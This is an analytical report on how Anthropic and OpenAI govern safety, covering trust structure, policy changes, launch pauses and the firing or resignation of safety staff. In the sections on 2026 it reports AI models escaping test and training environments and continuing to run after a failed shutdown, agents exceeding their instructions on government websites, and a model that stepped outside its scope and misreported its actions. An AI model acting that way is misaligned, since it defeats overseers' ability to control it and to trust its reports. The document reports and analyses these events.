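Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. At OpenAI in 2023, staff overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a special class of share that lets them vote on certain limited matters, including some decisions about control. This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors who want more profit, but it protects the trust much less if the founders and staff come to believe that the trustees are endangering the company.

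Large business partners may have influence without votes. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but Microsoft helped decide who would oversee Altman at OpenAI without having a vote there. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It had $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of that, and needs customers and investors to stay enthusiastic so it can pay the rest.

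The founders have less personal reason than most to put money first, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But each owns about 240 million shares, and at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, the fifth they kept would be worth more than $4 billion.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a better test of its leaders' intentions than its share structure is. The first version, published in September 2023, set out levels of danger modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle infectious agents, and required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable before the necessary safeguards were ready.

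In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made the policy easier to meet. It narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models to exclude some sophisticated attacks by the company's own staff. About a week later, it applied that level of protection to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised more reporting about risks, but kept the commitment to delay development only for narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone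 if it stopped training models while competitors kept going.

Kaplan's reasoning may be right, since a company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to less careful rivals and may hardly reduce the danger. But Anthropic knew about competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to stop, which showed that its leaders could remove the commitment once they thought it unwise. The 2024 version of the policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, but the trustees' advice on this change is not public.

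In November 2026 Anthropic reached one of the policy's most important thresholds, which concerns AI systems that greatly speed up AI research. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended filing dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not base this on what current models had done, although METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

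The early announcement counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to hide the danger could have waited for more evidence. But it had smaller consequences for the company than it would have had under the original policy, because Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause even if others did not. The share sale went ahead, and trading began nine days later.

### Amodei's proposals

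Dario Amodei's answer to competition is to ask governments to slow everyone down. He had argued in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call.

Amodei gave details in November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The laws would also let the government block training it considered too risky, and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

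The waiting period could be a serious restriction. A company that produces a much stronger model every 120 days, and immediately uses each one to develop the next, would go through about three generations a year. If a 60-day wait were added to each cycle, it would go through about two, and with a 90-day wait about 1.7. The effect would be smaller if researchers could make good progress during the wait without the new model.

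Such a law would hurt Anthropic's business. According to Mowshowitz, the company presents AI systems that improve their successors as the core of its business plan in the filing, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to build them. Critics of ethics washing expect companies to support only mild rules, and a law that slowed this work would be stricter than that.

But rivals would have to wait too, so Anthropic's position relative to them might not suffer. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. A company worth over a trillion dollars can afford expensive tests and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly restrict companies with models strong enough to speed up research.

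The proposals leave open what Anthropic should do if no law passes. Mowshowitz understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone. The company is therefore asking governments to impose some of the restraint it has decided not to impose on itself. That is consistent with Kaplan's argument, but it makes Anthropic's conduct depend on legislators.

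### Setting an example or speeding up the race

Defenders of Anthropic think a careful company at the frontier can show competitors what is practical and can speak to governments with authority. An academic who proposed a 90-day wait would have little idea how much it would burden a company, but Amodei runs one that would have to obey it. If 80,000 Hours is right that Anthropic's safety framework influenced OpenAI's, the founders may have done more for safety at OpenAI from outside than they could have by staying.

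Anthropic's influence can also weaken other companies' safety commitments. A competitor that adopted a safety framework because Anthropic had one may feel free to loosen it now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

Critics think the founders' good intentions mattered less than the technology they built. Some call the founders "moderate accelerationists", people who speed up AI development while explaining each step as a contribution to safety. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The critics say every competitor learned from the paper how to make progress. Amodei and Christiano also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later made chatbots easier to sell.

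Amodei's circle thought someone else would soon have built large language models anyway. The critics reply that Google's executives refused to invest heavily in them even after GPT-3 and changed their minds only when ChatGPT appeared. Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT. On this view, the founders brought the race forward by several years, and no later safety work could make up for the lost time.

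This is a good reason to doubt that progress was inevitable, but most of it concerns what the founders did at OpenAI. It better supports the claim that safety-minded insiders can speed up a company than the claim that leaving to start Anthropic sped up progress. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, starting the race before Anthropic released its first chatbot in 2023. The episode supports both Anthropic's claim that it was willing to give up a commercial lead and its later argument that one company's restraint does not stop the others.

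Since then Anthropic has become one of the strongest competitors, which makes it harder to argue that its products put no pressure on rivals. Not all of its researchers believe that the extra speed has produced a solution. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, has remarked that there is not yet a plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Defenders can answer that this is why careful researchers need access to the most advanced models. But the founders argued that building those models would help make them safe, so the lack of a plan is a serious problem for a company that expects its systems to speed up AI research.

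Records from other companies would help show how much Anthropic has accelerated the race. The critics' case would be much stronger if internal documents from OpenAI or Google showed that managers brought launches forward, increased spending or shortened tests because of a new Claude model. If their schedules depended mainly on each other and on the supply of chips, Anthropic would bear less of the blame. Lawsuits can make such documents public, as Musk's did with Sutskever's memo.

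Researchers could test the claim that Anthropic sets standards for other companies by comparing when each company adopted its safety practices and what those practices involve. The best evidence would be an expensive measure that Anthropic introduced without being required to by law or customers, and that rivals then adopted and kept. Written policies would be weaker evidence, since a company can copy another's policy without changing its own launches.

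Anthropic's decisions would be informative when safety and commercial success clearly conflict. Defenders should expect it to hold back a valuable model for safety reasons even when a competitor is about to release an equivalent, or to support a law that restricts Anthropic more than its rivals. Critics should expect it to find a reason to go ahead each time. A similar test for the trust would be a dispute in which its directors voted to stop something the founders wanted, and the founders and employees left the trust's powers intact.

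## Safety teams and launch decisions

Anthropic's founders can give safety research as much computing power as they like. At most AI companies, safety staff have to ask managers for it, then persuade others to act on what they find. Their influence can therefore show in how much a company spends on their work and whether it changes a launch because of their results. OpenAI has the longest public record of both.

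### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, which was less than a fifth of what it would later have. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge and 400 two years later, the pledge covers 20 units, or 5% of the new total.

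Fortune reported in May 2024, citing sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share never came close to the promised 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Few safety teams will be better placed to win a budget, since a co-founder ran this one and the company had publicly promised it a specific share. But nobody outside OpenAI could check how much the team received, and it could not take chips from the people training and selling models.

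The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left and wrote that no leading company was ready. The Mission Alignment team, which Joshua Achiam had led since September 2024, helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI ended it in February 2026, moved its six or seven members to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Neither team was responsible for approving models, so closing them probably affected launches less than closing a testing team would have.

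In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one manager. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

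The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

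The two accounts agree on most of the facts. In both, senior specialists are each responsible for one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. For launches, the practical question is whether anyone still combines their findings, and OpenAI says Jain does.

### The argument over a separate team

OpenAI reportedly described the Preparedness changes as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The company also has a better reason for putting safety staff inside model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) argued that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as they become more capable. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because the models involved had escaped from a test environment. The company said it now applied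 its main alignment methods at more stages of training, for example by improving the systems that score a model's behaviour to detect unsafe conduct, which is work that people who test only finished models can't do.

A company can also easily deny a separate team resources, as Superalignment's history shows. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can sometimes fix a problem without asking for their own budget. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the best ways of controlling existing models came from researchers mainly concerned with future ones.

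The best argument for a separate team is that somebody needs to see all the risks together. A model might fall just short of the danger level in both hacking and automating research. The specialist in each area might pass it, while a team responsible for both could worry that the model would improve its own hacking tools.

A merged organisation can also hide disagreements. Glaese is responsible for both research progress and safety, and can settle a conflict between them before it reaches Altman or the board committee that can halt releases. That may produce quicker and better-informed decisions, but the people with the most power to stop a launch will hear fewer of the arguments against it.

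Outsiders are much more likely to notice when a company closes a separate team than when specialists inside a research group start spending half their time on something else. But a separate team can also give a company cover by misleading the public. In one of the clearest examples from OpenAI's history, the company had a reputation for about ten months for devoting a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment when, according to Fortune's sources, it was not doing so.

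OpenAI made its most expensive safety decisions in August and September 2026, after the merger. This suggests the merger didn't leave safety staff powerless, though the decisions also followed the company's worst incidents. A company could keep most safety staff in model development and have a small independent group report to the board.

### How many people work on safety

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman in August of that year that only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety were still there. He described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. At the trial in May 2026, Zico Kolter put the number of safety staff at about 200. The two counts aren't comparable, because Kokotajlo included only people who worked on the dangers of future systems, while Kolter also included those who build guardrails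 for current products.

Rohin Shah, who helps lead AGI safety research at Google DeepMind, wrote in August 2024 that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible for the size of the team, depending on who was included. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025. Different definitions of a safety team are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

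A large team may still lack authority, but three people cannot test a leading model thoroughly, whatever powers they hold.

### Earlier launches

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, staff and more than 50 outside experts tried to provoke harmful behavior from the model, and OpenAI trained it further to refuse more forbidden requests. OpenAI said the final model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. The safety work clearly changed the product, but its effect on the release date is less certain. The company spent the same months making GPT-4 more useful, and Microsoft was already using a version of it in the Bing search engine in February.

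The launch date of GPT-4o, in May 2024, determined how long OpenAI could test it. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that staff had squeezed the main tests for catastrophic risks into a week. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. A member of the Preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but not the best way to do them. The schedule therefore left staff no time to investigate an ambiguous result.

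A manager at Google may have weakened an objection to a launch before it reached the people making the decision. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended against launching Bard, the company's first answer to ChatGPT. Their director, Jen Gennai, reportedly edited their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks. Gennai said that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether to launch, and that her changes corrected mistakes and listed additional risks. Google released Bard as a limited experiment and said it did so partly because of these debates. The reviewers may therefore have influenced how Google launched Bard, although they did not stop the launch.

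Safety staff at xAI seem to have had less success. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had resisted guardrails on the company's chatbot, Grok, and that three members of the safety team had recently left. By then, users were making sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. This pressure led xAI to restrict the feature that month, which its own staff had apparently been unable to get it to do.

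### Slowing Astra in August 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and restored this access in stages. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. But other work continued, and OpenAI said that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

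On 7 August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a model that had not taken part in the break-in. Early tests suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

The decision cost OpenAI money and delayed its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delays may have cost much more. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate their output. The Superalignment pledge was also for 20%, but of a much broader total.

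Some of the credit belongs to safety-minded insiders who may have had no part in the argument that summer. OpenAI published the first version of the framework in 2023, so the people who wrote it had already given managers a rule for this situation, and other staff had built the tests that triggered the rule. Anyone who counts only objections made at launch will miss this influence. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework, just as Anthropic rewrote its policy, so executives still had to choose to follow it.

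They were also under outside pressure. Rep. Ted Lieu's office was promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, and TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown. Altman gave a different explanation. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety.

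Anthropic also temporarily paused some advanced training, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Two companies with very different leaders and safety structures took similar steps after similar incidents. This suggests the incidents mattered more than any particular insider at OpenAI, though both companies had safety staff arguing for caution.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". OpenAI said it had strengthened the model's protections against harmful cyber actions and had introduced an alignment test that could block a model even from internal use. That test addresses a weakness in the board committee's power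 to halt releases, which can't prevent accidents that happen inside the company before a release.

### The September pause in training

On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. A few hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three months.

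According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's suspension of training also covered evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI linked the suspension to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

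In August OpenAI had said that staff who suspected a breach of a critical security boundary should pause the model unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied here, the model ran for about five times as long as the rule allowed. The safety staff had already persuaded the company to pay for monitoring and adopt a strict rule, but these measures were not enough when the shutdown failed.

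The escape and the disclosures are the most likely causes of the pause. Staff may have pressed for it, but any sensible executive would have done the same just after their shutdown system failed. Senior research staff were also calling for care. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recently written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution", as OpenAI noted in a policy statement. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing for a slowdown, but pressure from the White House cannot explain the decision, because President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

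Three days after the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. The goal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement could give safety staff a great deal of power if training could not continue without their signature, but would give them much less if the people running the training could approve the documents themselves.

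### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the company said it was holding the model back.

AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that, according to Jain, the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the scope it was given and whether it reported what it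 had done. These faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its authority is harder to catch if it also misreports its actions.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected the cynical explanation that OpenAI wanted publicity for a model supposedly too dangerous to sell, but doubted it because investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems and many people in AI sincerely believe in the dangers. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit, but that no private company should be making such decisions alone.

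The commercial sacrifice was still limited. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI intended to build later versions on GPT-6.1's underlying model. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

OpenAI also said it would work on the faults that had kept it from releasing GPT-6.1, though Jackson noted that outsiders could not verify this. The staff who objected to the model may have won a short delay, and perhaps a successor with fewer of those faults.

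### How much credit insiders deserve

Several causes usually come together in a delay. The table sets them out for the five OpenAI decisions.

| Decision | Staff objections | Recent incidents | Press and government pressure | Commercial cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing GPT-4 for months, 2022–23 | Testers found many faults, but no public dispute over the date | None prominent | Little | Modest, since no rival sold a clearly better model |
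| Launching GPT-4o on time, 2024 | Some staff complained of haste | None comparable to those of 2026 | Little before the launch | High, with a Google event the next day |
| Slowing Astra, August 2026 | No public objection, but the company's framework required it | Hugging Face break-in | Threats of legislation | Research delays and more monitoring |
| Pausing training, September 2026 | Chief scientist urged caution | Escape on 20 September and agents exceeding their instructions | Pressure from lawmakers, but Trump opposed slowing down | Potentially high, since the pause had no fixed end |
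| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers raised concerns after poor test results | The same incidents | The same, with a White House meeting the next day | Moderate, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale |

Staff complained about GPT-4o when there was little outside pressure, and the launch went ahead on time. But in June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the launch of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers first needed clearance from the US government. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent, which suggests that it would not have chosen the delay itself. These cases support the view that insiders need an ally outside the company.

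GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that insiders change what companies do, because outside pressure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI held back that model and not others. The company had launched two related models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about a week earlier under much the same pressure. Lawmakers and journalists may have made executives more willing to listen, but they had no access to GPT-6.1's test results. OpenAI's researchers found that the model was worse than its predecessor. Sol and Luna may have been less risky, but somebody inside the company still had to establish that.

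OpenAI's standard, that each model must behave at least as well as the last one, does little good if the last one was already dangerous. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Some invented numbers show how the credit could differ between the two September decisions. Suppose OpenAI would have withheld GPT-6.1 in 90 of 100 similar situations with the researchers' objections, and in 30 without them. The objections would then have made the difference in 60 of the 90 cases in which it withheld the model, or about 67%. Suppose also that the escape would have led to a training pause in 80 of 100 situations even if no safety staff had argued for one, and in 90 if they had. Their arguments would then have made the difference in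 only 10 of the 90 pauses, or about 11%.

The true figures could be very different. Internal records could narrow the range by showing when researchers first recommended against launching GPT-6.1 and whether executives had already decided to hold it back.

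## What happens to insiders who object

On 1 October 2026, three days after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns, but the three dispute this. Whoever is right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs this way may be less willing to raise concerns.

### Exit and voice

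In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). He argued that complaints carry more weight when managers believe the person might leave and when losing them would hurt the organisation.

Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who cared most about good service switched first. The railways lost the people most likely to complain, and they had little reason to improve because public money covered their deficits. Staying can fail too, as it did for officials Hirschman discussed who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, and could predict and discount their objections.

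### Google and OpenAI before 2026

In December 2020, managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, while Gebru says the company fired her. Her threat to leave was credible, but Google's managers evidently thought they could do without her.

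More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, searched old emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for moving confidential files out of the company. It promised to change how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures. The paper came out the following month and was very widely read. Google did not suppress the criticism, but it lost two of the people best placed to act on it.

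Daniel Kokotajlo got a clearer result from OpenAI. When he left in April 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox reported the terms in May. Altman said he was embarrassed. OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo kept his shares. His demand was specific and easy to meet, the documents proved his point, and every current employee with shares had an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's approach to building AI did not change. He later told Fortune that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish about risk.

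After Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI that same month, its leaders replied that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI also set up its Safety and Security Committee before the end of May. OpenAI has not said that the departures of Leike and Sutskever led to the committee, but they probably contributed. If they did, the two may have done more for oversight by leaving than they had recently managed inside the company.

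### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

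Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure on it, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse the company of breaking its rules. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

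Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there vested. Mills contrasted this with researchers who had resigned from Google and other companies after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but a warning that damaged the whole industry would hardly have raised their value. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

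Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so the company could easily replace him, and he announced his exit without first trying to bargain. Any effect therefore had to come through people outside the company. Members of Congress reacted within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. Their support is far from enough to pass it.

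The speaker of the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October as the city considered its own AI bills. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared, and Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that they could not say how large the risk was. Coxon's resignation thus helped to bring the companies' representatives before lawmakers in public, with a former colleague present.

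The most concrete change at a company came on 12 September, when Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators more access. Coxon's posts may have hastened the promise, but the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed the public and was part of the reason for Coxon's own decision. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano the day after Coxon's posts, but they probably did not prompt the appointment, since a board is unlikely to have found and vetted a new director overnight.

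### The October firings

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, but published no details. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats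 with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
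- Balesni says a manager told him on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

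OpenAI had reasons to worry about secrecy that were unrelated to silencing critics. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind Astra, which the three researchers deny leaking. Police had also arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but people who care about security also commonly use them. The researchers' best point is that OpenAI gave Korbak nothing in writing, which makes the charge against him impossible to answer. Until OpenAI publishes specifics or a court examines them, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished three people for safety work, enforced a reasonable rule, or did some of both.

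Earlier disputes followed a similar course. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, said he received an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relayed his account that interviewers asked him about his team's loyalty to the company before he was dismissed in 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking, as Google had accused Mitchell of taking files. Safety staff who work with outside experts have to share some information. An employer that wants to dismiss them can therefore usually find a breach, but the same need to share usually lets someone who really leaked claim to have been doing safety work. Clear written rules about what staff may share would make both abuses harder.

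The three asked for such rules in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They also urged the company to keep its models monitorable and to honour its promise to outside evaluators. They wrote that the abrupt firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In a memo reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an OpenAI research leader replied that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

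This chilling effect depends less on OpenAI's motive than on what the remaining staff believe. If they cannot tell which act led to Korbak's dismissal, the safe choice is to talk to METR less. So far the evidence for the effect comes mainly from the three people who were dismissed. Better evidence would be staff raising fewer concerns internally, or evaluators finding that their contacts had become more guarded.

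The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut off METR. It did not, and in November it named METR as one of four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, but their letter has no legal force.

### David Robinson's resignation

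David Robinson left OpenAI by choice, and no public evidence connects his departure to the firings. He led the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years there. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He argued that new laws alone would not be enough because the problem lies in the companies' culture. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

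The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown during the September escape supports his argument. His former job also bears on whether insiders provide cover. Outsiders read launch reports partly for reassurance, and the person in charge of 12 of them thought the company was moving too fast. The reports may still have been accurate, but readers could not tell from his name on them that he had these doubts.

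### When employees object together

Groups are harder to replace than individuals. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was small for Google, and the company was competing hard for AI researchers, so it had little to lose by giving way.

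The victory didn't last. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons, less than seven years after making it. Its managers had already become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, set up anonymous channels to directors and regulators, and not retaliate against staff who go public when other channels fail. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, used his name. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of the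 recklessness they alleged. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, but confidentiality agreements were among the things the signatories objected to. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October, and legislators later adopted some of the letter's ideas.

Former employees got more from regulators than from their old managers. In April 2025 a group of them joined independent experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The attorneys general eventually allowed it, but on conditions that included the safety committee's power to halt releases. Other groups also lobbied, so the former employees can claim only part of the credit.

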